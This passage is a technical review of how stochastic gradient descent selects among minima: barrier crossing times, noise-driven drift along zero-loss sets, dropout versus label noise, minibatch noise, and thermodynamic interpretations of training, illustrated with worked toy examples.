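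The temperature in these runs was high relative to the loss. The zero function has a loss of 0.3125 here, which at T = 0.2 lowers its probability by only a factor of about 5. In the one-unit example at T = 0.02, the dead half becomes equally probable at λ = 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to a time of about 5 × 10¹² under the rule λ_eff ≈ 1/(2t).

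## How long selection takes: crossing barriers and drifting along a valley

The shape of the low-loss region largely determines how close the distribution of the weights comes to the Gibbs distribution in a limited number of training steps. If the minimisers lie in separate valleys, noise has to push the weights over a barrier, and the time this takes grows exponentially as the temperature falls, whereas in one connected valley the weights can drift between minimisers without climbing.

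### Crossing a barrier

Let B be the height of the lowest pass out of a valley, measured from the valley's lowest point. While Langevin dynamics stays in the valley, the probability density of the weights at the pass is about exp(−B/T) times the density at the bottom. The weights therefore rarely reach the pass, and the mean time to cross it grows like exp(B/T). For B = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10⁴ at T = 0.01 and 5 × 10⁸ at T = 0.005.

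The theory goes back to Kramers and Eyring, and Freidlin and Wentzell later made it systematic, according to *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025). For a single weight, Kramers's formula for the mean crossing time is

2π / √(h_min h_pass) · exp(B/T),

where h_min is the curvature at the minimum and h_pass is the size of the (negative) curvature at the pass. Take L(x) = 0.1(x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of 0.1 between them. The curvatures are 0.8 and 0.4, so the crossing takes about 240,000 units of time at T = 0.01 and 5 billion at T = 0.005. With a step size of 0.1, that is 2.4 million steps and 54 billion steps.

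A well's width also affects how long the weights stay in it, but only through the factor in front of the exponential. In equilibrium the weights cross the pass between two wells equally often in both directions, so the share of time they spend in each well is proportional to the average length of a stay there. In the example of two equally deep wells with ten weights and curvatures of 1 and 100, the odds were 10¹⁰ to 1 in favor of the flat well, so an average stay there lasts 10¹⁰ times as long as one in the sharp well.

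These times limit how far equilibrium arguments apply to training. When the flat well was higher by 0.1, the deeper, sharper well became the more probable one only below T = 0.0043. If the pass is another 0.1 above the flat well, exp(B/T) at that temperature is already about 10¹⁰. A run that starts in the flat well will stay there, even when the Gibbs distribution gives the sharper well more probability.

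### What a climb costs under SGD

SGD with a constant learning rate η takes steps

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + Z),

where Z is the random error in the gradient. If Z is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, each step adds a random displacement of variance η²σ². Langevin dynamics adds 2Tη in a time η, so the two match at T = ησ²/2.

That comparison is reliable over a fixed time but not over the time it takes to cross a barrier, because the errors of the continuous approximation accumulate and the crossing time grows exponentially as η shrinks. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, avoid this problem by extending Freidlin and Wentzell's theory to the discrete steps.

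The theory assigns a cost S to every path γ through weight space, and the probability that SGD follows the path closely is about exp(−S/η). For Gaussian noise the cost is

S = ∫ |dγ/dt + ∇L(γ)|² / (2σ²) dt.

A path that follows gradient flow downhill has zero action. The uphill path with the least action retraces gradient flow backwards, with dγ/dt = ∇L. The integrand is then 2|∇L|²/σ², and |∇L|² is the rate at which the loss rises along the path, so a climb of height B has action 2B/σ². Its probability is exp(−2B/(ησ²)), which is again exp(−B/T).

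With two valleys, the *energy* of each one is the cost of reaching it from the other. With more, the energy of a valley is the smallest total cost of a set of moves that connects every other critical region to it. (A critical region is a connected set of points where the gradient is zero, so saddle points and maxima count as well.) Azizian and colleagues prove that, in the long run, SGD is found near region i with probability proportional to

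exp(−Eᵢ/η),

up to a small error in the exponent. It spends an exponentially small share of its time away from the critical regions, and for every saddle or maximum there is some minimum that it visits exponentially more often.

If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the height of the pass cancels in the difference between two energies, leaving Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ². To leading order, the long-run distribution is then the Gibbs distribution at T = ησ²/2. The theorem treats a whole connected valley of minimisers as a single region, and it cannot separate two minima with equal energies.

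### Why the lowest loss need not win

If the strength of the noise varies from place to place, the valley with the lowest loss may not have the lowest energy. Suppose the left valley lies 0.1 below the pass and the gradient noise there has variance 1, while the right valley lies 0.2 below the pass and has variance 4. The energy needed to climb out is 2 × 0.1/1 = 0.2 for the left valley and 2 × 0.2/4 = 0.1 for the right. At η = 0.01, SGD favours the shallower left valley by a factor of exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. This factor grows as the learning rate shrinks.

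In trained networks, the noise does vary. Azizian and colleagues take up an observation by Mori and colleagues that the variance of the gradient noise in deep learning is roughly proportional to the loss, and they also let it grow with the curvature. With one weight and a noise variance of σ²λL, where λ is the curvature at the minimum, a small rise dL costs 2dL/(σ²λL). The whole climb costs

(2/(λσ²)) · log(L_pass/L_min).

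The effective barrier to leaving a valley now depends on the valley's depth through a logarithm, but is divided by its curvature λ. With σ² = 1 and a pass at loss 0.1, a flat valley with λ = 1 and a lowest loss of 0.02 has an effective barrier of 3.2. A valley with λ = 4 and a lowest loss of 0.001 has a barrier of only 2.3, although its lowest loss is twenty times lower. At η = 0.1, SGD favours the flat valley by a factor of about 10,000. Azizian and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for several weights.

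In this formula the cost becomes infinite as L_min goes to zero, because the noise disappears along with the loss. The theorems exclude that case because they require some noise in every direction at every point. A network that can fit all its examples exactly violates this requirement unless a penalty such as weight decay keeps the gradients of individual examples away from zero. The theorems also require the loss to grow without limit far from the origin, which again rules out the hyperbola uv = 1 without weight decay.

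### The deepest trap sets the mean time

In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) show that the mean number of steps SGD takes to reach the global minimum grows like exp(E/η), with matching upper and lower bounds as the step size η gets small. E depends on the starting point and reflects more than the difficulty of the easiest route.

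Their main example is a function of two weights with three valleys in a row. The global minimum is at one end, the run starts in the middle, and there is a second-best minimum, a trap, at the other end. Give the middle valley a loss of 0, the pass to the global minimum 0.10, the pass to the trap 0.12, and the trap −0.05. At T = 0.01, leaving out the factors in front of the exponentials:

- The direct crossing takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000.
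- A run falls into the trap about e⁻² = 0.135 times on average before it succeeds, because the pass to the trap is higher by 0.02.
- Each visit to the trap lasts about e¹⁷, or 24 million.

The trap therefore adds e¹⁷ × e⁻² = e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, to the mean time. The exponent 15 is the climb from the bottom of the trap to the pass that leads to the global minimum, divided by T. The height of the pass between the middle valley and the trap cancels, because raising it makes visits to the trap rarer and longer by the same factor. About 88% of runs never enter the trap and finish in a time of about 22,000, so the mean is much longer than a typical run.

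Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction with 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the mean time was nearly linear in 1/η. A fitted line had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97. The times also fell into two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour.

If every local minimum of the loss is global, as theorems prove for certain network architectures, then E is zero from every starting point, and the time to reach the global minimum grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Barriers then do not delay the search for a perfect fit, and the slow part of selection is the movement among the perfect fits.

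All of this assumes light-tailed noise, for which very large kicks are exponentially rare, so the weights have to climb out of a valley by a long run of small steps against the gradient. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* argues that real gradient noise is often heavy-tailed, and that escape times under light-tailed noise would be implausibly long at the usual small step sizes. Under heavy-tailed noise, one large kick can carry the weights out, so exit times grow only like a power of 1/η, with a prefactor that depends on the valley's width. For example, if the probability of a kick larger than z falls like z^(−1.5), SGD stays in a valley of half-width 1 for about (1/η)^1.5 steps, which is 1,000 at η = 0.01, almost regardless of the valley's depth. Flat valleys are still favored if they are also wide.

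### A slow push along a connected valley

Now suppose that the weights have reached a connected zero-loss set. Shalova and colleagues describe many kinds of training noise with a single recipe,

w ← w − η∇L̂(w, ξ),

where L̂ is a version of the loss that depends on random numbers ξ₁, ξ₂, … as well as on the weights. These numbers are independent, with mean zero and variance s², and a new set is drawn at every step. Setting them all to zero gives back the ordinary loss, L̂(w, 0) = L(w).

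For small noise, expand the gradient in powers of ξ:

∇L̂(w, ξ) ≈ ∇L(w) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂ᵢ∇L̂ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ∇L̂,

where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to ξᵢ, taken at ξ = 0. Average over the noise. The linear term vanishes because each ξᵢ has mean zero. In the quadratic term only the products with i = j survive, and each contributes s². The average step is therefore

−η∇L(w) − ηs²∇R(w), with R(w) = ½ Σᵢ ∂ᵢ²L̂(w, 0).

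The noise raises the average loss at w by s²R(w). Away from the zero-loss set, ∇L dominates and the weights descend as usual, in order 1/η steps. On the set, ∇L is zero, and the push from R moves the weights by about ηs² per step, so they need about 1/(ηs²) steps to travel one unit.

The push generally points partly off the zero-loss set, but the loss gradient keeps the weights close to it. If the push moves them a distance δ across a valley of curvature h, the gradient pulls them back with strength hδ. The two balance when δ is about s²/h times the slope of R, which is tiny for small s². Nothing opposes the push along the valley, so movement in that direction keeps adding up.

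The two-weight model shows both effects. Suppose we add independent noise to each weight before computing the gradient, so that L̂ = ((u + ξ₁)(v + ξ₂) − 1)²/2. Then R = (u² + v²)/2, half the trace of the Hessian, and on average the noise acts exactly like weight decay of strength s². With η = 0.1 and s² = 0.01, each step multiplies u² − v² by about 0.998, and weights that start at (4, ¼) reach about (1.08, 0.93) after 2,000 steps. At the flattest point of the valley, (1, 1), the noise pushes the weights straight towards the origin, so they settle at (0.995, 0.995) instead.

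Shalova and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise. As η and s go to zero, the path of the weights, with time measured as ηs² times the number of steps, converges to the solution of

dW/dt = −P∇R(W),

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the zero-loss set. This is gradient flow again, but on R and along the set. Its limit has no randomness, because over this many steps the random kicks average out.

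### When the noise leaves no average push

For some kinds of noise, R is the same everywhere, so it gives the weights no push. Langevin noise adds a term w·ξ to the loss, which averages to zero. Label noise adds a random error to the targets, which raises the average loss by the same amount for all weights. Only random kicks of size ηs then move the weights. The sum of k independent kicks has size about ηs√k, so the weights need about 1/(η²s²) steps to move one unit. With η = 0.1 and s² = 0.01, this is 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for noise that has an average push.

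The kicks also produce a drift of their own. Let a be the position along the valley, h(a) the curvature across it and δ the distance from its floor, so that the loss is about ½h(a)δ². The slope of this loss along the valley is ½h′(a)δ². It pushes the weights towards smaller curvature whichever side of the floor they are on. The average push depends on how widely the weights scatter:

- **Langevin noise.** The kicks are equally strong everywhere, so the scatter is narrower where the valley is steeper, and the average of δ² is T/h. The push is −(T/2)h′/h, the slope of −(T/2) log h. This is the entropy term in the free energy, now in the form of a force.
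- **Label noise.** An error in the target moves the weights by an amount proportional to √h, so steep parts of the valley receive stronger kicks. This exactly offsets the stronger pull back to the floor. The average of δ² is about ηs²/2 everywhere, and the push is −(ηs²/4)h′, which lowers the curvature itself and not its logarithm.

Shalova and colleagues' second theorem covers both cases. The limit is now in η alone, and s may stay fixed. In general, the limiting motion along the valley is random, with a drift. For Langevin noise, it is a random walk that never settles at one point but drifts towards a smaller product of positive Hessian eigenvalues. Label noise pushes the weights only perpendicular to the valley, so in the limit they move along it deterministically, towards a smaller trace of the Hessian.

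Hofmann works out label noise in the two-weight model without assuming tiny steps. The factor 1 − η²(uv − 1)² by which each step multiplies u² − v² still applies, except that the error now includes the noise in the target and no longer dies out. Near the flattest point the average squared error is s²/(1 − η), so u² − v² shrinks at the rate

η²s²/(1 − η)

per step. At η = 0.1 this is 11% faster than the small-step formula. The journey from (4, ¼) that took 2,000 steps with noisy weights takes about 40,000 with noisy labels, by the small-step formula.

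*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) studies the same kind of motion in wider networks. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their starting values. Label noise makes the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually moves training into the rich regime, where the weights change substantially. This may happen for the same reason as in the two-weight model, where at (4, ¼) an error in the target moves v sixteen times as far as it moves u, and the oscillations of v gradually shrink the large weight u.

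The minimiser reached also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* shows that under label noise Adam, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, stops drifting where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries is stationary along the set of minimisers. A minimiser with diagonal entries (4, 0, 0) has a larger trace than one with (1, 1, 1), 4 against 3, but a smaller sum of square roots, 2 against 3. Plain SGD with label noise would drift from the first to the second if a path of decreasing trace connected them, whereas Adam tends to favour curvature concentrated in a few weights.

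### Dropout and label noise can choose different functions

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step and scales up the others to compensate. If p is the probability that a unit drops out, the noise variance is s² = p/(1 − p). Like weight perturbation, dropout changes the average loss, so it acts within about 1/(ηs²) steps. For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, R is the sum of the units' squared contributions to the output, averaged over the training examples.

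DropConnect, a variant, switches off individual weights. For small p, its R on the zero-loss set is the sum of the losses the network would have with each weight deleted in turn. In both versions, R doesn't depend on how a unit's strength is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight model, R equals 1 everywhere on the hyperbola, so neither kind of dropout moves the weights from (4, ¼) towards (1, 1). Dropout can, however, change the function the network computes.

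The earlier example had input (2, 1), target 2 and coefficients w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂. Weight decay selected (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) among the perfect fits. The two kinds of noise select other fits.

- Dropout lowers (2w₁)² + w₂², which is smallest when both units contribute equally, at (½, 1).
- Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian. Once each pair of weights is balanced, this is 8|w₁| + 2|w₂|, which is smallest at (0, 2).

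On the new input (1, 0), the three solutions give 1, ½ and 0. In general, dropout spreads the output across many units, as a penalty on squared coefficients does, while label noise concentrates it in a few, as a penalty on absolute values does. Shalova and colleagues find the same contrast in a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares, u² − v².

These are their results for the common kinds of noise, with N training examples and squared error. The step counts are scales for η = 0.1 and s² = 0.01, and the actual time also depends on how steeply the quantity falls along the set.

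| Noise | Quantity that falls along the zero-loss set | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each weight | Half the trace of the Hessian | 1,000 |
| DropConnect (Gaussian) | ½ Σ wⱼ² ∂²L/∂wⱼ² | 1,000 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | Squared contributions of the units | 1,000 |
| Label noise | Trace of the Hessian, divided by 2N | 10,000 |
| Langevin noise | Log of the product of positive eigenvalues, plus random motion | 10,000 |
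| Minibatch noise | None | No motion on either scale |

### Minibatch noise stops at zero loss

The last row of the table concerns the noise that almost all training has. Minibatch SGD fits the recipe if L̂ is a weighted average of the losses on the individual examples,

L̂(w, ξ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 + ξᵢ) ℓᵢ(w),

where 1 + ξᵢ is N/m if example i is in the batch and 0 if it is not, and m is the average batch size. This expression is linear in ξ, so R is zero and there is no average push. The kicks are (η/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w). On the zero-loss set each ℓᵢ is zero, its lowest possible value, so each ∇ℓᵢ is zero too and the kicks vanish. The weights stay where they first reached the set, even after 1/(η²s²) steps.

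In this calculation each example enters a batch independently, so the batch size fluctuates, while standard SGD splits the data into batches of fixed size. The kicks vanish in both cases. Shalova and colleagues also show that adding minibatch noise to label noise or dropout does not change which quantity falls. They conclude in their abstract that regularisation needs some additional source of noise.

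That conclusion holds for small steps on a set where every example has zero loss. It fails if, for example, the set contains the same input twice, with targets 0.9 and 1.1. The best prediction for both copies is 1, where each still has a nonzero gradient, and sampling one at random has the same effect as label noise of variance 0.01. Weight decay also stops the individual gradients from vanishing. Minibatch noise at larger learning rates, and before the loss reaches zero, needs separate treatment.

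### Where the theorems came from

Katzenberger's *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold* (1991) supplied the main mathematical tool, which was later applied to neural networks. The paper considers a random process with a strong drift towards a surface. The drift carries the process to the surface almost at once and then keeps it close. In the limit, the process follows a stochastic differential equation on the surface. In training, ∇L provides the strong drift and the zero-loss set is the surface.

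Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) analysed label noise in neural networks. Hofmann credits both papers with showing that SGD with label noise drifts towards flat minima at a rate proportional to η²s². Li and colleagues then used Katzenberger's theorem to derive the full limiting equation for noise that averages to zero at every point. Shalova and colleagues extended the method to noise that also changes the average gradient, such as dropout, and in doing so found the faster time scale.

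### What real training breaks

The theorems assume that the zero-loss set is smooth, that the Hessian has the same number of positive eigenvalues everywhere on it, and that these eigenvalues stay above a fixed positive number. A crossing like the one in x²y² violates all three conditions. ReLU networks have kinks where a unit switches on or off, so the results apply only until the weights leave a region without kinks.

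Even in smooth networks, the drift approximation becomes inaccurate when some positive eigenvalues are very small. The weights return to the floor of a valley with curvature h in about 1/(ηh) steps. The approximation requires this time to be much shorter than the 1/(ηs²) steps of the drift, so h must be much larger than s². At s² = 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.001 is too flat to hold the weights in place, and the drift moves them along it as if it belonged to the zero-loss set.

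Dropout noise is often not small. With p = ½, s² is 1, and the weights may leave the zero-loss set. Suppose n equal units must together produce an output of 1. The average loss with dropout is lowest when the full network's output is n/(n + s²), which is 0.67 for two units and 0.999 for a thousand. The small-noise approximation is therefore better for wide layers than you would expect from s² alone.

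Learning rates are not small either. For label noise in the two-weight model, Hofmann's factor 1/(1 − η) becomes 1/(1 − ηh/2) at a point with curvature h. At (4, ¼), where h is about 16, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the drift five times as fast as the small-step formula gives. As ηh approaches 2, the factor diverges and descent becomes unstable across the valley.

Training may also end before the drift has gone far. Averaging label errors over a batch of 128 examples divides the variance of the noise they add to each step by 128, which lengthens the drift's time scale from 10,000 steps to about 1.3 million. Two hundred passes over 50,000 examples in batches of this size take only about 78,000 steps, and some of those are needed to reach low loss. Label noise can have a visible effect in such a run only if the trace of the Hessian falls steeply along the zero-loss set or if the steps are large.

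## The noise of stochastic gradient descent

Langevin dynamics settles to a Gibbs distribution because its noise is equally strong at every point and in every direction, and its steps are infinitely small. Minibatch SGD meets none of these conditions, so the quantity it lowers is not, in general, the free energy of the loss.

### How minibatch noise differs

For squared error, the gradient on example k is, up to a constant, the network's error on that example times ∇f(Xₖ), the gradient of its output. The noise in a step is the gap between the average of these terms over the batch and their average over all examples. It follows that minibatch noise:

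- acts mainly across the zero-loss set. The kicks are combinations of the vectors ∇f(Xₖ), and near a perfect fit these are the directions in which the loss curves. In the two-weight model, every kick points along (v, u), at right angles to the hyperbola.
- varies from place to place. An error of a given size produces a kick 2.8 times as large at (4, ¼) as at (1, 1).
- vanishes where the network fits every example.

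Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, found that the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradients, which gives the strength of the noise in each direction, can have a rank of only 1% of its dimension. There is then no noise in the other 99% of directions.

Researchers disagree about whether the noise is Gaussian. Critics objected that early evidence for heavy tails pooled the noise across weights instead of across batches. Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) responded in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* by fitting the noise separately for 150 random weights in each of three ResNets (a common type of image network). In the smallest network, a heavy-tailed distribution with its own exponent for each weight had about half the fitting error of a Gaussian. In the two larger ones, the advantage was smaller than the spread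 of the errors. Part of the advantage is automatic, because the Gaussian is a special case of the heavy-tailed family. When all the weights shared one exponent, the heavy-tailed distribution fit worse than the Gaussian in all three networks.

### Steady states that circulate

An example with two weights shows what unequal noise does to the long-run distribution. Let the loss be L = (x² + 3y²)/2. Each weight receives noise of the usual Langevin strength at temperature T, but both receive the same kick at the same moment. The Gibbs distribution would make x and y independent. Here they have a correlation of 0.87, and the density is proportional to exp(−Φ/T) with

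Φ = 2x² − 6xy + 6y².

The points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same loss. At T = 0.01, the first is about 160,000 times as probable.

The weights also circulate. A kick carries them out along the diagonal x = y. The loss pulls y back three times as fast as x, so they return closer to the x-axis. On average they travel clockwise around an ellipse once every 3.6 units of time, while their distribution stays the same. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state. Langevin dynamics at equilibrium has no such flow, because every move is as frequent as its reverse.

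Chaudhari and Soatto modelled SGD in continuous time. In their model, the long-run density of the weights is exp(−Φ/T), where Φ depends on both the loss and the noise covariance and matches the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. SGD therefore minimises a free energy with Φ in place of the loss. They also argued that the weights of deep networks follow closed loops instead of jittering around a minimum, and supported this with a Fourier analysis of a small network trained on MNIST.

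Unequal noise can change the distribution without causing circulation. Label noise, for example, spreads the weights equally far across steep and shallow valleys. Flat minima then no longer have a volume advantage, although the noise still pushes the weights towards them.

The effect of the noise also depends on the shape of the minimum. In *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026) proved that for convex losses that grow like |x|^m near the minimum, with noise that does not vanish there, the weights scatter over a distance proportional to η^(1/m). At η = 10⁻⁴, this distance is of order 0.01 for a quadratic minimum and 0.1 for a quartic one. The scatter follows a bell curve for m = 2 but generally not for flatter minima. Their bound on the number of steps needed to reach the steady state grows like η^−(m−1), which is 10⁴ for the quadratic and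 10¹² for the quartic. The bound is probably pessimistic, since a rough scaling estimate gives 10⁶ for the quartic, but even that is longer than many training runs.

### Fitting a temperature to SGD

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested whether SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy, U − TS, in practice. Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

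They trained a four-layer convolutional network (ConvNet) on CIFAR-10 in two sizes. The 8-channel version was too small to fit all 50,000 training images, but the 64-channel version could fit them. They trained each version at 28 learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 1, for 1.6 million steps per run with batches of 128. Because of normalisation layers, the network's output depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length still affects how far each step turns it, so they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step.

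To estimate the entropy, they took N = 1,000 points from a stretch of the training path, linked each point to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. If ℓ is the total and D is the number of weights, the estimate is

S = D log ℓ − (D − 1) log N.

More spread-out points have longer links and so give a higher entropy estimate. An accurate estimate would need a number of samples exponential in D, so this one is assumed only to rise and fall with the true entropy.

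For each learning rate, they then looked for a T at which that learning rate gives the lowest U − TS. On smooth curves, this T is the slope dU/dS. For example, if a slightly higher learning rate raises the loss by 0.02 and the entropy by 10, T is 0.002.

In the small network, the loss, the entropy and the fitted temperature all rose with the learning rate. The fit covered 18 of the 28 rates. It excluded the lowest, at which training had not settled, and the highest, at which the weights moved almost at random over the sphere. The large network gave the same result at 11 intermediate rates. At low rates, however, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout the run, and the temperature, in this case computed from changes over time, fell towards zero. The patterns were the same with ResNet-18 and with the CIFAR-100 images.

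Vanishing noise would produce the fall to zero. The noise vanishes when a network can fit every example, because the gradients of individual examples shrink together with the full gradient. Otherwise the individual gradients stay nonzero at the best weights, and the noise persists. The large ConvNet was between the two cases. Its minibatch gradients shrank as the 0.78 power of the full gradient, whereas an exact fit to every example implies a power of 1. The power approached 1 when the network was trained on fewer images.

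Fitting a temperature in this way is a weak test of the hypothesis. Whenever the loss is an increasing, convex function of the entropy across learning rates, a suitable T exists at every rate and rises with the learning rate. The circulating example passes this test exactly, because its average loss is T and its entropy is log T plus a constant, so dU/dS = T. But the Gibbs distribution with the same average loss has an entropy higher by log 2, so the circulating distribution doesn't minimise the free energy. The fit can't detect this because it compares SGD only with SGD at other learning rates. A stronger test would predict T from the measured gradient noise.

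The entropy estimate is another reason for doubt, because it would tend to rise with the learning rate even if the weights were far from any equilibrium. A thousand points span at most 999 dimensions, far fewer than the number of weights, and points on a path are farther apart when the steps are larger.

### An ideal gas of weights

A second study includes weight decay and makes sharper predictions. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, again use networks whose output depends only on the direction of the d weights, but they let the length r change. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the weight vector and so lengthens it slightly, while weight decay of strength λ shortens it. If the noise is equal in all directions along the sphere, the direction follows a Gibbs distribution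 and the length settles where

λ · r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) · T.

This is the ideal gas law pV = RT, with weight decay as the pressure p, r²/2 as the volume V and (d − 1)/2 as the constant R.

In real networks the noise is unequal, so the energy in the Gibbs distribution is again an unknown potential and not the loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could therefore not check directly whether their networks minimise a free energy. They tested two other predictions on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. The length followed the predicted law except at large η and λ. The entropy obeyed a relation from thermodynamics,

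∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2,

to within about 3%, after they smoothed the noisy estimates.

This relation holds for many distributions that are not Gibbs distributions. The length r is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), and its contribution of (d − 1) log r to the entropy gives exactly (d − 1)/2 on the left-hand side. The direction depends on η and λ only through their product, so its contribution cancels. The experiment therefore confirms how the length scales and that the direction depends on the product ηλ, but it does not show that training minimises a free energy.

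### The effective loss of finite steps

The size of the steps changes what training lowers, even apart from the noise. Gradient flow on L for a time η moves the weights by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

to second order, because the gradient changes along the way. One step of gradient descent moves them only by −η∇L. To find a loss whose flow ends where the step does, add a correction C to L. This changes the movement of the flow by −η∇C, which cancels the extra term if ∇C = (η/2)H∇L. The gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, so C = (η/4)|∇L|².

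The same calculation applies to the loss L_B on each minibatch B. Averaging over batches gives the effective loss

F = L + (η/4) · E|∇L_B|².

The added term is η/4 times the mean squared minibatch gradient, which equals |∇L|² plus the total variance of the gradient noise, so it penalises places where the noise is strong. In the two-weight model with label noise of variance s², the term equals (ηs²/4)(u² + v²) on the hyperbola. The slope of this term gives the push towards flat points that the noise produces at small learning rates.

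### Entropic forces

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call the added term an effective entropy, and the force from its slope an entropic force. This term measures the size of gradients, whereas the earlier entropies measure volume or spread. SGD lowers it, whereas the free energy falls as the earlier entropies rise. The two kinds of entropy can also predict different motion. With Langevin noise, the mean squared gradient is |∇L|² plus a constant, so the entropic force is zero everywhere on the zero-loss set. Langevin dynamics still drifts towards flatter points there because the weights scatter around the valley floor, and averaging over batches leaves out this scatter.

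One observation supports the added term. Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 epochs (passes through the data). The squared gradients then grew, as expected if the lower learning rate weakened the penalty on them.

The theory's main result is that F can share only those symmetries of the loss that preserve the length of the weight vector, such as rotations and swaps of two neurons. A scaling symmetry, such as multiplying u and dividing v by the same factor, changes the gradients, so F doesn't share it. The quantities that gradient flow conserves therefore drift under SGD, and the endpoint depends less on the starting point.

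For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and minibatch gradients g₁ and g₂, any local minimum of F with weight decay λ satisfies

η(E|g₁|² − E|g₂|²) = 2λ(|W₁|² − |W₂|²).

The layers have equal weight sizes when there is weight decay and the steps are tiny, and equal gradient sizes when there is no weight decay. In other cases, the balance is between these two. The equation holds for ReLU and linear networks because both have the scaling symmetry.

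Gradient balance can select among networks that compute the same function. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, without weight decay and in the limit of small η, deep linear networks at the lowest point of F have essentially the same hidden layers, up to rotation and scale, even when the networks receive differently transformed versions of the same data. The result no longer holds if weight decay replaces the gradient term.

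### Towards sharper or flatter regions

A minimum with balanced gradients is not necessarily flat. Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs learns to copy its inputs, and the targets contain noise with a standard deviation of 1 for the first output and 0.1 for the second. The outgoing weights of the hidden unit that serves the second output receive noise from both outputs, because SGD also perturbs the weight connecting that unit to the first output. The unit's incoming weights receive only the weaker noise of the second output. To balance the gradients, the unit's weight to the second output has to be about 2.7 and its weight from the second input about 0.38.

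The formula of Ziyin and colleagues then gives a Hessian trace 2.3 times as large as that of the flattest network that computes the same function. If the second standard deviation is 0.01, the trace is 18 times as large. If the two standard deviations are equal, SGD selects the flattest network. SGD that starts at the flattest network can therefore move to a sharper one that computes the same function.

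In their experiments with a two-layer linear network, more unequal noise gave sharper solutions, up to the point where training became unstable. A deep nonlinear network showed the same trend. They suggest that unequal noise may affect language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others. The theory does not explain all the sharpening they saw. Late in one run, the sharpness and the gradient term rose together, which they attribute to higher-order effects of the step size.

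### Why training cannot run backwards

A later paper, *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), gives a better justification for the word entropy. It connects the gradient term to entropy production, which measures how far a process is from being reversible. If we take one gradient step forward in a valley of curvature h, then one step back using the gradient at the new point, a displacement δ becomes δ(1 − ηh) and then δ(1 − η²h²). With η = 0.1 and h = 2, the weights return to 0.96δ instead of δ. For any loss and small η, the difference between the starting and final weights is 2η times the gradient of (η/4)|∇L|². The paper derives the same term from three other measures of irreversibility, and the four agree numerically at small learning rates.

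Ziyin and colleagues also warn against treating the learning rate as a temperature, since it scales the drift as well as the noise. Their evidence comes from a two-layer transformer trained to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the targets corrupted. After 1,000 steps at a common learning rate, they raised or lowered the rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a simple linear model it led to larger ones. They explain that a large network has many flat directions along which it can move to a less noisy region, while the linear model has only one minimum. The result fits the theory, but the transformer was trained with the Adam optimiser, and one small task is limited evidence.

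### Large steps select flat minima without noise

With full batches, the effective loss doesn't favor one perfect fit over another, because the gradient is zero at all of them. But its derivation assumes that ηh is small, where h is the curvature of the valley. Each step multiplies the displacement δ from the valley floor by 1 − ηh. When the steps are large enough that h is above 2/η, each one overshoots the floor and lands farther from it, so gradient descent can't settle there.

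The two-weight model shows what happens instead when gradient descent runs without noise from (4, 0.26), just off the hyperbola, with η = 0.2. The curvature there is about 16, above the stability limit of 10, so the error uv − 1 changes sign at each step and roughly doubles in size, from 0.04 to −0.09, 0.20 and so on until it reaches −5.8. These swings shrink u² − v², and after eight steps the weights are at (0.64, 1.33). They then settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the curvature is 2.4.

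If the curvature is only slightly above the limit of 2/η, the same process is gentler. The weights oscillate across the valley, and on both sides the slope of the loss along the valley pushes them towards lower curvature, as it does when noise scatters them. The oscillation dies out once the curvature is below 2/η.

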